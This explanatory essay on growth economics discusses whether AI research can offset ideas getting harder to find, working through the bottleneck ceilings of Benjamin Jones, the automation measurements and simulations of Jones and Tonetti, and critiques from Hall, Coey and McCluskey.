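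This may well explain part of the slowdown in growth since the 1970s, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of the whole pattern. Markets would have had to deteriorate for about 70 years at almost exactly the pace needed to cancel a 23-fold rise in research. The essay says it would be an "incredible coincidence" if the effects of policies and events happened to add up to steady growth, and the same reasoning counts against its explanation. Weak competition for customers also can't directly explain why doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers.

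### The burden of knowledge

If ideas have become harder to find, the cause affects how much better institutions could help. Clancy's review mentions several possible faults in how people organise research, including companies' retreat from basic science and the use of citations to judge scientists. Better institutions could presumably fix some of these, but other explanations would apply even if institutions were perfect.

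One reason ideas may be getting harder to find is the burden of knowledge, which Benjamin Jones described in 2009. Researchers have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and the amount to learn keeps growing. They can respond by studying for longer, or by specialising and relying on colleagues for the rest. Jones found signs of both, with inventors getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams. In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) found similar signs in AI research, where the average paper had more references and co-authors in 2023 than in 1983.

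Longer training alone can't explain much of the 41-fold fall in research productivity. A scientist who starts independent work at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of a career. If the burden of knowledge explains much of the rest, it must do so mainly through specialisation. A chemist may never learn that a physicist solved the same problem, and a team of eight specialists has to spend time explaining things to each other.

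AI could relieve this burden more directly than almost any earlier technology. Every new chemist has to learn chemistry from the beginning, whereas a company can train a model once and run many copies of it. One model can also draw on more fields than any one person could master. If AI replaces specialist colleagues, research teams should shrink, which is one of the signs Clancy is watching for.

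The benefit would be largest in fields where the knowledge researchers lack is already written down somewhere. Even if an AI system could draw on every paper about batteries, someone would still have to test a new material to find out how it behaves.

### Searching through combinations

The other explanation starts from the idea that inventions combine existing ones. Edison tried combining thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Clancy explains the economist Martin Weitzman's model of this process. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs are useful, researchers gain 49 new ideas, which they can combine with the old ones and each other. The next round produces 61 more, and after a few further rounds the number of ideas grows extremely fast.

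Money eventually limits this explosion. By the sixth round there are 153 million new pairs to test. If each test costs $1 million, all of US GDP in 2020 could pay for only 21 million of them. From then on, the pace of invention depends on how many tests society can afford, and having more pairs to test no longer speeds it up.

Weitzman's model counts useful ideas without asking how good they are. In a later model, Charles Jones assumes that each combination has a random quality, and that quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. Beating the best existing technology then becomes extremely difficult:

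| Quality of the best existing technology | Average number of combinations to try before finding a better one | Ideas needed to form that many combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 44 | 6 |
| 3 | about 740 | 10 |
| 4 | about 32,000 | 15 |
| 5 | about 3.5 million | 22 |

The last column allows combinations of any size, so each added idea doubles the number of possibilities. The values in that column still rise slowly, even though the number of combinations in the middle column grows very fast. Jones shows that these two effects can balance and produce steady exponential growth, but only if researchers can sift through the combinations for free and spend money only on the promising ones. If every trial costs money, progress slows because budgets can't keep up with the number of combinations.

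Good scientists seem to skip most of the useless combinations. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless ones never entered his mind. But there may eventually be too many possibilities for scientists to do this, and AI could help them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe AI as a "prediction machine" that estimates which combinations are worth testing. They divide the scientific process into choosing a question, thinking of an idea, designing a solution and testing it, and argue that AI can help with all four. So far it has helped most with design, in data-rich fields such as biology. They expect people's judgement to remain essential where data is scarce.

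Suppose a prediction machine makes each trial ten times as likely to succeed. A laboratory whose best material has quality 3 then needs about 74 trials to find a better one, instead of 740. Once its best material reaches quality 4, it needs about 3,200 trials even with the machine, which is more than it needed at quality 3 without it. To keep progress steady, the predictions would have to keep improving or the number of trials would have to keep rising.

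Agrawal and colleagues get a more optimistic result from their own model, partly because they set phi at 1, which means a single improvement in research productivity raises growth permanently.

The same three economists were more cautious in a 2018 model that Clancy describes, arguing that no AI could search every combination efficiently forever. Just 266 ideas can form about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent office has more than 150,000 detailed categories of technology.

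No search can check this many possibilities, but a good one doesn't have to. The board game Go also has more possible positions than the universe has atoms, yet computers play it better than any person because good positions have features in common that a program can learn. Whether AI can search for new materials or drugs this way depends on whether the good ones are similar enough and whether researchers have enough test results for a program to learn the pattern.

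### How much AI research it would take

Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. Suppose AI supplied a tenth of that effort today, human researchers supplied the rest, and the number of human researchers stopped growing. If the two kinds of effort add together, AI's contribution would have to grow elevenfold in the first 13 years, or about 20 percent a year. As AI's share of the total rose, the required growth rate would fall towards 5.5 percent a year.

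Erdil and Besiroglu reported that computing prices halve every two and a half years. If that trend continues, a constant budget will buy about 32 percent more computing each year. AI could then plausibly keep growth going after the supply of human researchers levels off, even if ideas are getting harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues think, provided it can take the researchers' place.

A sudden jump in research effort would also achieve more than one might expect from the phrase "harder to find". Suppose all research effort, including experiments, rose tenfold at once and then went on doubling every 13 years. Technology would at first grow ten times as fast. After 13 years, the economy would have made about 45 years of progress at the old pace, but growth would have fallen to less than twice its old rate. The economy's lead over its old path would eventually level off at about 43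 years.

These calculations are too optimistic if what holds growth back comes after discovery. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group (the think tank where Goldschlag works), warns that even Amodei's country of geniuses might not bring a productivity boom. It suggests that growth may be held back by factors such as the slow spread of ideas between companies, a labour force that grows more slowly, and large companies that use political influence to keep out competitors. More AI research wouldn't remove any of these by itself.

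But Fort and colleagues' results don't imply that extra ideas would be wasted. Suppose new ideas add 3 percentage points to annual growth and other problems subtract 1, leaving 2 percent. If AI doubled the contribution of ideas and the other problems stayed the same, growth would rise to 5 percent. More research would fail to raise growth only if something stopped companies from using the additional ideas, or if the other problems grew too.

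Fort and colleagues suggest that part of the decline in growth that patents don't explain may have occurred because companies now learn less from each other's inventions. If so, companies that use AI in research could pull far ahead of competitors while TFP for the whole economy rises only a little. The Economic Innovation Group notes that leading companies were already pulling away from the rest.

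## How far unautomated research tasks hold back the rest

If AI can replace researchers, more research by AI can sustain growth as ideas get harder to find. So far, AI can replace them in some tasks but not others. Benjamin Jones built his model to work out how much the remaining tasks slow research as a whole.

### Three quantities

Jones argues that anyone predicting what AI will do for a field of research has to take a position on three things: the share of research tasks machines do, how well they do them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

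"Machines" here include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. Jones measures bottlenecks as 1 − 1/sigma, so his central value of −1 corresponds to a sigma of ½.

Bottlenecks also affect how to measure AI's ability. Benchmarks usually report the percentage of questions an AI system gets right. This average works well for an exam, but suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. A system that gets each step right 98 percent of the time would complete only about 13 percent of such projects without a mistake. Someone therefore has to check its work, which adds another research task.

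Jones would prefer benchmarks built from whole research projects. He describes one called PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that graders can mark separately. In 2025 the best AI system could do 21 percent of them, which gives a rough automation share for that kind of work. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the method is now more useful than the result.

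### The ceilings

The research budget is fixed in the model, so the results describe progress per dollar. In the United States and other rich countries, researchers' pay makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Jones therefore assigns the other third to machines.

Suppose a project takes 12 months and sigma is ½. If the laboratory divides its budget in the best way, time is split in the same proportions as money. Machine tasks take a third of each, so they last four months and human tasks last eight. If the machines become infinitely productive, only the eight months of human tasks remain. The laboratory can also spend the money it saves on machines to hire 50% more researchers, which cuts the eight months to five and a third. The project is then 2.25 times as fast, which is the largest speedup that better machines can produce.

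The general formula, for machines of unlimited ability, is:

ceiling on the speed-up = (1 / share of spending on tasks AI can't do)^(1 / (1 − sigma))

It has the same form as Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the whole economy, except that Jones counts spending where they count tasks.

Even 2.25 is too high if AI can't do all the machine tasks. Much of the non-labour budget pays for buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes, which AI doesn't replace. If AI does only half the machine tasks, it removes two months instead of four and saves a sixth of the budget, which lowers the ceiling to 1.44.

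The ceiling on the speed-up rises much faster when AI takes over human tasks as well. If machines of unlimited ability take over a quarter of those tasks, a year-long project has six months of human work left. The laboratory can spend its whole budget, rather than half of it, on the remaining tasks, so the project takes three months, a fourfold speed-up. If the machines take over 90 percent of the human tasks, the ceiling is 225 times, and the project takes less than two days.

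The table shows how these ceilings depend on sigma.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Sigma near 0 | Sigma = ⅓ | Sigma = ½ | Sigma = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 5.2 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 15 times | 58 times | 225 times | about 3,400 times |

Machines can deliver most of the possible gain without being anywhere near infinitely productive. If they take over no new tasks and sigma is ½, making them ten times as productive as they are today speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and making them a hundred times as productive doubles its speed.

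Amodei asks about the marginal returns to intelligence. Jones answers that, for small improvements, making machines 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by 1 percent times the machines' share of the budget, or about a third of a percent. The return falls as machines improve, because a laboratory spends less and less of its money on tasks that have become cheap.

### What a tenfold speed-up requires

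Jones defines AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of 10 to 20. With sigma at ½, the formula gives a tenfold ceiling when the tasks AI can't do take about 32 percent of today's budget. Human tasks now take 67 percent, so AI has to take over tasks that make up slightly more than half of that spending, however well it does them. If it takes over the cheapest tasks first, it has to take over an even larger share of the number of tasks.

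If AI does exactly half of the tasks, the ceiling is nine times. Beyond half, each additional task that AI takes over greatly reduces how good the machines have to be. The next table uses Jones's assumption that people and machines each do half of all research tasks at the start.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machine productivity needed for a tenfold speed-up, compared with today |
|---|---|
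| 50% | impossible |
| 60% | about 120 times |
| 70% | about 24 times |
| 80% | about 11 times |
| 90% | about 6 times |
| 100% | about 4 times |

Full automation would make progress just 2.25 times as fast if machines stayed only as cost-effective as they are now (last row), because automation helps only to the extent that machines do the work more cheaply than people.

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years is roughly a tenfold speed-up, so this threshold applies to it. Jones concludes that a "country of geniuses in a datacentre" wouldn't achieve that speed-up if more than half of human research tasks have to happen outside a computer. Jones counts a task as automated if a robot carries it out on the AI's instructions, but not if a technician does.

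The required share also depends heavily on sigma. It falls to about 30 percent of human tasks if sigma is ⅔ and rises to 85 percent if sigma is close to zero.

### The evidence for strong bottlenecks

Jones's most direct evidence is a 2019 study of teams with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. They scored scientists and inventors by how often others cited their work, then examined how well people with different scores did together. Suppose one scientist's papers usually get 100 citations and another's get 10. Leaving aside any general benefit of teamwork, an ordinary average would predict 55 citations for a joint paper, while a harmonic average would predict 18, much closer to the weaker partner's record. They estimated sigma separately for hundreds of fields and found it below 1 in all of them. In the typical field it was about ½, the value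 that corresponds to a harmonic average.

This is good evidence that weaker members hold teams back, but the study varied the people rather than the machines. Co-authors can often take over parts of each other's work, whereas more data analysis can't replace a missing experiment, so sigma between tasks could be lower than the study suggests. Over several years it could also be higher, because a laboratory where analysis takes almost no time or effort can choose projects that need fewer experiments.

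Jones notes that the same method would work for machines. Researchers could give teams different amounts of AI help with particular tasks and measure how much the finished work improves. This experiment would be very useful because a sigma of ⅔ instead of ½ doubles the fourfold ceiling and multiplies the highest ceiling by 15.

Amdahl's law provides an exact case of a harmonic average. If a computer program runs its steps one after another, and new hardware makes a fraction p of the running time s times as fast, then:

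speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If p is a third, infinitely fast hardware makes the program only 1.5 times as fast. Jones's ceiling is higher, at 2.25, because a laboratory can put what it saves on the automated steps into the slow ones. The comparison suits research whose steps happen one after another. If all the steps run at the same time and the project needs every one of them, its speed depends only on the slowest step, as it would with a sigma of zero. Amdahl's law also assumes the mix of work stays fixed, but people with faster computers often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

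Jones also draws on the history of research tools. Statistical software can analyse a million observations in seconds. He says the calculation would take him a lifetime by hand, and he would make mistakes. Yet economists' understanding of the economy doesn't seem to advance ten times as fast as it did before such software. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, but astronomers still puzzle over dark matter and doctors still can't cure many diseases.

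In an April 2026 talk, which the San Francisco Fed published as *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), he made the same point about the whole economy, where total factor productivity has grown modestly despite enormous gains in computing.

How much we can learn about sigma from this history depends on how much of the work computers took over. Suppose calculation took 5 percent of economists' research budgets before computers. Making it free would have sped up research by 11 percent if sigma is ½ and by 67 percent if sigma is 0.9. People could easily miss either change in a field with no agreed measure of progress. If calculation took 30 percent of budgets, research would have become twice as fast if sigma is ½ and 35 times as fast if sigma is 0.9, and everyone would have noticed a 35-fold speed-up.

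Computers also saved economists much less time than the comparison with a lifetime of hand calculation suggests. Without computers, economists asked questions that needed less arithmetic instead of spending their lives on a single regression. And if economics was getting harder, better tools may have kept progress from slowing.

The combined evidence makes it very likely that sigma is below 1 for most research. It is much less certain that sigma is ½, and the largest ceilings depend heavily on that value.

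### Objections to the ceilings

In a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) points out, as Jones reports it, that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the research. One reason may be that new tools create new human tasks. A detector that records far more collisions, for example, gives physicists more data to check and more background noise to rule out.

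New tasks would make a tenfold speed-up harder to reach. If AI takes over 60 percent of human tasks and sigma is ½, the speed-up is at most 14 times. If every five automated tasks also created one new task for people, as large as the old ones, people would have 52 percent as much to do as before instead of 40 percent, and the maximum speed-up would fall to about eight times.

Hall also examines the figures for how research budgets divide between people and machines, which Jones's ceilings depend on. If AI could replace only a fifth of spending instead of a third, the lowest ceiling would be 1.6 instead of 2.25.

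The ceilings might also be too high for science as a whole. A single laboratory that saves money on machines can hire more researchers at the going wage. If every laboratory does this, there aren't enough trained people, and much of the money goes into higher salaries. With a fixed number of researchers and sigma at ½, the ceiling falls from 2.25 to 1.5 if AI takes over no human tasks, from 4 to 2.7 if it takes over a quarter, and from 225 to 150 if it takes over 90 percent. Jones assumes fixed wages because research is only about 3 percent of the economy, but that small share is a better reason to ignore the effect on ordinary wages than the effect on scientists' pay. He did tell his San Francisco Fed audience that bottlenecks are good for the people who remain necessary, because more of the money goes to them.

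However, the research budget might grow. In the model, doubling spending also doubles the initial rate of progress. If AI made each research dollar four times as productive, governments and companies would have good reason to spend more. Jones argues that society already invests far too little in research, estimating that each dollar brings at least five dollars of benefits.

A more basic problem is that AI in this model can take over tasks or get better at its own, but it can't make people better at theirs. A chemist with good AI advice about which compounds to test learns more from each test, even if AI does none of the testing. If AI advice doubled what people achieve at their remaining tasks, every ceiling would double, so 2.25 would become 4.5 and 4 would become 8.

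Jones recognises that treating creative work as just another set of tasks loses something. In his talk, he compares research to a corridor of closed doors, most of which lead to broom closets and a few to palaces. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many new stable materials as researchers already knew, which Jones compares to labelling many of the doors. People still have to open them by making and testing the materials. But good labels would let people open fewer doors for each discovery, and his equations leave out that benefit.

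### Why a burst of automation fades

These ceilings apply to the speed of research just after AI improves. If phi is below 1, the extra growth then fades, as it does after any one-off jump in research effort.

Suppose technology is improving by 2 percent a year, and research effort is growing just fast enough to maintain that rate. AI then makes research four times as productive and improves no further. That fourfold gain is Jones's ceiling when AI takes over a quarter of human tasks.

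| Years after the jump | Growth if phi = −2 | Growth if phi = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 3.7% |

How much the same jump in research eventually advances technology depends on phi, which reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. With phi at −2, technology ends up 1.6 times as advanced as it would have been, a lead of about 23 years, compared with 16 times and about 139 years with phi at ½.

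Clancy's claim that only the rate of automation matters in the long run is consistent with ceilings that depend on the share of tasks AI does, because the share determines the ceiling's current height while the rate determines how fast it rises. Benjamin Jones also co-wrote the model behind Clancy's claim, and both models treat human tasks in the same way. If machines take over 2.3 percent of the remaining human tasks each year and sigma is ½, the ceiling rises by nearly 5 percent a year, which is automation's contribution to effective research effort in the earlier growth formula.

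For example, when AI goes from doing none of today's human tasks to doing 90 percent, the ceiling rises 100-fold, from 2.25 to 225. If that rise is spread over a century, it adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth when phi is −2. If it takes ten years, effective research grows by nearly 60 percent a year for a decade, and growth is very high for a time but falls back once automation stops. Both paths eventually leave technology about 4.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but the faster path reaches that level generations earlier.

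### Averaging again across industries

Even if research in a field speeds up tenfold, the economy may not, because Jones's double bottleneck adds a second average across industries.

Suppose people spend half their money on industries where AI raises productivity growth from 2 to 20 percent a year, and half on industries that stay at 2 percent. The economy grows by 11 percent at first. But the fast industries' products become cheaper, and if sigma between industries is also ½, people spend a shrinking share of their money on them. After ten years that share is about 31 percent and the economy grows by about 7.5 percent a year. After twenty years the share is 16 percent and growth is 5 percent, and after 50 years growth is close to 2 percent again. The economy still ends up nearly four times as productive as it would have been without AI.

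Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Jones illustrates it with restaurants, which still rely on cooks and waiters much as they did 50 years ago. People now spend far more on eating out than on computers because computers improved so much. Speeding up the whole economy tenfold would therefore require faster progress in most industries, including those where machines have helped least.

AI may be better suited to those industries than earlier machines were. Jones points out that it can help with medical diagnosis, legal documents and driving, all part of the services that make up much of a modern economy. If AI raised productivity there, slow-growing industries would hold back the rest of the economy less.

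Jones also thinks a far smaller acceleration would be extremely valuable. Over 150 years, living standards rise about 15-fold at 1.8 percent annual growth and about 47-fold at 2.6 percent, which he compares to three Industrial Revolutions. The higher rate is 1.44 times the lower one, the same as his ceiling for AI that does half of today's machine tasks and no human ones.

But a one-off 1.44-fold speed-up wouldn't keep growth at 2.6 percent for 150 years if phi is below 1. With phi at −2, it would make technology only about 13 percent more advanced in the long run than it would otherwise have been. To sustain the extra 0.8 percentage points of growth with sigma at ½, machines would have to take over an additional 1.2 percent of the remaining human research tasks every year. After 150 years, people would be doing about a sixth of the tasks they started with.

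## How fast the last tasks can be automated

In Benjamin Jones's model, lasting growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how quickly this has happened in the American economy since 1950, then used the result to simulate the future. The March 2026 draft of their study gives the full method and includes a warning that its numbers may change. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a later version, *Past Automation and Future AI*, on 23 November 2026.

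### Measuring past automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in Aghion and colleagues', production takes many essential tasks, and companies automate a task once a machine costs less than a person. They set sigma at 0.3. The machine and the person cost the same at the moment of the switch, so productivity rises only afterward, as the machine keeps improving and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti doubt, for example, that a college graduate without a computer is much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

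TFP growth therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = improvement in people and other factors + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks. They considered hiring research assistants to research each industry's history, but instead asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry. Each task had to be something people could do in principle, and had to exist both in 1950 and today. For car making, their examples included assembling engines and fitting windscreens. A language model then estimated the percentage of each task that machines did, with estimates spaced roughly ten years apart. The average across tasks gave the automation share.

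In American private business, the share of tasks done by machines came to 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines thus took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In computer manufacturing, the rate was 4.2 percent a year.

Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". A language model's estimate of how much of a task machines did in 1957 is hard to check. The instructions for car making include a question about the fraction of farms that had automated each task, presumably left over from the instructions for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The lists also leave out work that didn't exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. If new human tasks keep appearing, as Hall suggests they do in physics, people's share of the work has fallen more slowly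 than these figures imply.

The method also assumes that the tasks machines take over need at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at things people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects.

On these assumptions, TFP in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and improvements in people and other factors contributed nothing (an estimated −0.1 percent at most). Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

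### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti find that if machines had kept improving at the same rate after 1950 but had never taken over another task, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. The machines would have become so good at their fixed set of tasks that those tasks would have cost almost nothing, and further improvement would hardly have mattered. Capital's share of income, which was 42 percent in 2023, would have fallen to roughly zero.

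The result is smaller for single industries, partly because most of those calculations assume automation stopped in 1987. Car makers would have lost 57 percent of their TFP growth, retailers and software publishers 50 percent, and computer makers 20 percent. Estimates also vary with the definition of automation and from draft to draft. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

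The table shows how the result for private business changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Growth from people and other factors, at most | Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement, at least | TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (sigma = 0.3) | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Sigma = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| Sigma = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
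| Sigma = 0.3, rate of automation halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | no figure given |

A loss of 134 percent means that TFP would have fallen. The last row, which matters most, covers the case where ChatGPT's answers overstate the rate of automation by a factor of two. People and other factors could then explain nearly all TFP growth, and machines may have improved hardly any faster than people. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in this case, but with a lead of 0.1 points, the minimum loss their method could establish would be less than 4 percent. The true loss might still be large, but that could no longer be established from the data.

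An error of that size would be easy to make. If automation had advanced at half the measured rate from 33 percent in 1950, the automation share would have been about 64 percent in 2023 instead of 81. Neither a person nor a language model could probably rule out 64 percent with confidence for a whole economy. The 87 percent is therefore best treated as an illustration of the model. It supports the idea that growth needs machines to take over new tasks as well as get better at old ones, but setting sigma below 1 already builds much of that into the model.

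The evidence for a low sigma is better. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of research on how easily machines replace workers, which finds an average of 0.3, and two newer studies that estimate 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits because they include companies' ability to automate more tasks, which sigma leaves out. Erdil and Besiroglu relied on a different survey with higher estimates, which partly explains their optimism.

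Jones and Tonetti also report that the share of income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power kept growing enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

### What happens when some tasks become free

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti calculate how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. If those tasks now make up a share s of GDP:

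rise in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(sigma / (1 − sigma))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP. Unlimited free software would make the economy about 2 percent larger if sigma is 0.5, and less than 1 percent larger if sigma is 0.3.

For a share of one-third and a sigma of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 1.5, while Benjamin Jones's gives 2.25. The formulas differ only in the exponent, which is 1 / (1 − sigma) in Benjamin Jones's version. In his model, the laboratory spends the money it saves on the remaining work, which multiplies the result by another 1.5. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so nobody moves to those tasks.

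| Tasks that become free | Sigma | Gain if freed resources stay idle | Gain if freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| One-third of GDP | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| One-third of GDP | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| Half of GDP | 0.2 | 19% | 138% |

The choice hardly matters for software, but it matters enormously for a third or half of the economy. Jones and Tonetti use the one-third share for a case in which AI takes over all cognitive work, and their formula leaves out any work the replaced office workers might do instead. This omission is reasonable for the first year or two, when few accountants can retrain as electricians, but too pessimistic for the long run. The last column is too optimistic, because it assumes these workers would be as productive in their new jobs as the people already there.

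The last row matches a figure from Charles Jones's journal article *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour and that labour made up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives 19 percent when sigma is 0.2, so he seems to have lowered sigma since March.

Such a low sigma also implies that failures greatly reduce output. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites two figures from Jones and Tonetti's study. If tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent. These figures again fit a sigma of 0.2. With a sigma of 0.5, output would fall by only about 8 percent.

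In Neely's example, flights across the United States had to stay on the ground because a new router at one radio site in Arkansas had overloaded the aviation network. A loss of 68 percent may be realistic for an hour or a day after such a failure. Over several years, companies would find substitutes or build backups, so the relevant sigma is probably higher for long-run growth than for an emergency.

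### Simulating the next century

In the simulations, machines take over tasks in research as well as in production. Society spends a fixed share of output on research, which produces ideas. These ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, output rises, and research gets more money.

Jones and Tonetti run two versions of their model. In the first, AI continues past patterns, and machines across the economy keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, the whole economy behaves like computer manufacturing, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster. Both versions set phi at −2 and assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year.

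If AI follows past patterns, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. If the whole economy behaves like computing, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

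These numbers have changed between versions. On the slow path, the gain by 2060 is 19 percent in Charles Jones's February slides and 15 percent in his May slides. On the fast path, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the May slides.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly ideas feed back into more ideas. When the last human tasks shrink towards zero without quite disappearing, Jones and Tonetti's formula for this is:

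feedback = [1 / (1 − phi)] × [people's gain + (capital's share / labour's share) × machines' gain]

When the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, people improve by 0.5 percent on both paths, while machines improve by 4.13 percent on the slow path and 9.96 percent on the fast one. Capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent. Growth explodes if the feedback is above 1, and the feedback is 0.95 on the slow path and 2.06 on the fast one.

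With a feedback of 0.95, growth approaches a steady rate instead of exploding, and if the population grows by 1 percent a year, that rate is 19 percent. The rate is very sensitive to the feedback, and at 0.90 it would be 9 percent. Jones and Tonetti also give a rough way to calculate the feedback from the measured rate of automation. Halving the rate of automation gives a feedback of between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on how much of the unexplained growth comes from people getting better at their tasks, and long-run growth of only about 1 to 3 percent. So if ChatGPT's estimate of past automation is twice the true figure, growth on the slow path might never speed up.

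### Why the paths look alike for decades

Jones and Tonetti run each version with three endings. In the first, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. In the second, about 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the third, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

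On the slow path, the three endings are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. People did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's measure. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, people's share takes about 109 years to fall to 3 percent. Whether the last 3 percent can be automated makes little difference until people's share is close to that level, because people still do those tasks either way. In the simulation, automation gradually speeds up, so the three endings diverge somewhat sooner.

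Growth of 2 to 3 percent for the rest of the century wouldn't settle the argument between Clancy and the people who expect explosive growth, because it would be consistent with both a later explosion and permanent bottlenecks. On the fast path, the two outcomes diverge within a few decades, because people's share shrinks much faster.

Even on the fast path, Jones and Tonetti's full model takes nearly 40 years to explode. They calculate that a simple process with the same feedback and starting growth would explode after 23 years. The full model takes longer because human tasks hold the economy back until machines have taken over almost all of them.

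### Is the past a good guide to AI?

The economist Dominic Coey, responding to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), calls the study a very reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform growth. He points out that almost nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago.

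One of his objections is that a new idea in the model improves machines at every task in the same proportion. In reality, the most expensive bottlenecks offer the largest rewards, so inventors should concentrate on them. But inventors had this incentive throughout the period Jones and Tonetti measured, so the rate of 1.7 percent already includes its effect. To raise the rate this way, AI would have to make inventors better at responding to the incentive, which may happen but needs its own evidence.

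Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose number grows with investment. But the model's machines already grow in number with investment, and they can do any task at which they are cheaper than people. Digital workers would change the result only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, so this objection is mainly a prediction that automation will speed up.

His doubts about the fixed numbers in the model seem stronger. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise phi. A rise from −2 to about −1.8 would be enough for an explosion, and a rise to −1 would increase the feedback on the slow path from 0.95 to about 1.4. However, with a feedback of 1.4 and starting growth of 2 percent, the simple calculation that gives 23 years for the fast path gives more than a century. A higher phi could therefore change where the economy ends up without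 changing the next few decades much.

Coey also notes that the model assigns each task entirely to people or entirely to machines. If AI helps people do the remaining tasks better, yearly improvement on those tasks could be well above 0.5 percent. That would raise growth immediately, as well as the rate growth falls to if some tasks always need people.

The model includes only one kind of idea, so it can't represent AI research speeding itself up, as Davidson and colleagues' model can. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

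Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disagrees mainly about timing. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than twice the highest figure in Charles Jones's slides. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when developers moved from systems built for one task to systems that apply what they learn to many tasks. Data that end between 2017 and 2023 would hardly show the effect. He cites measurements by the research organisation METR, which show AI completing increasingly long tasks, as evidence that the trend has changed.

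Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably still do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey thinks AI will do better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. He expects general-purpose robots at about the same time, because they mostly need more computing power, more data and ordinary engineering. After that, he thinks growth will be limited by shortages of things like energy rather than by human labour. He sees sigma as a side issue, because people's slow improvement no longer limits growth once machines do all the necessary work.

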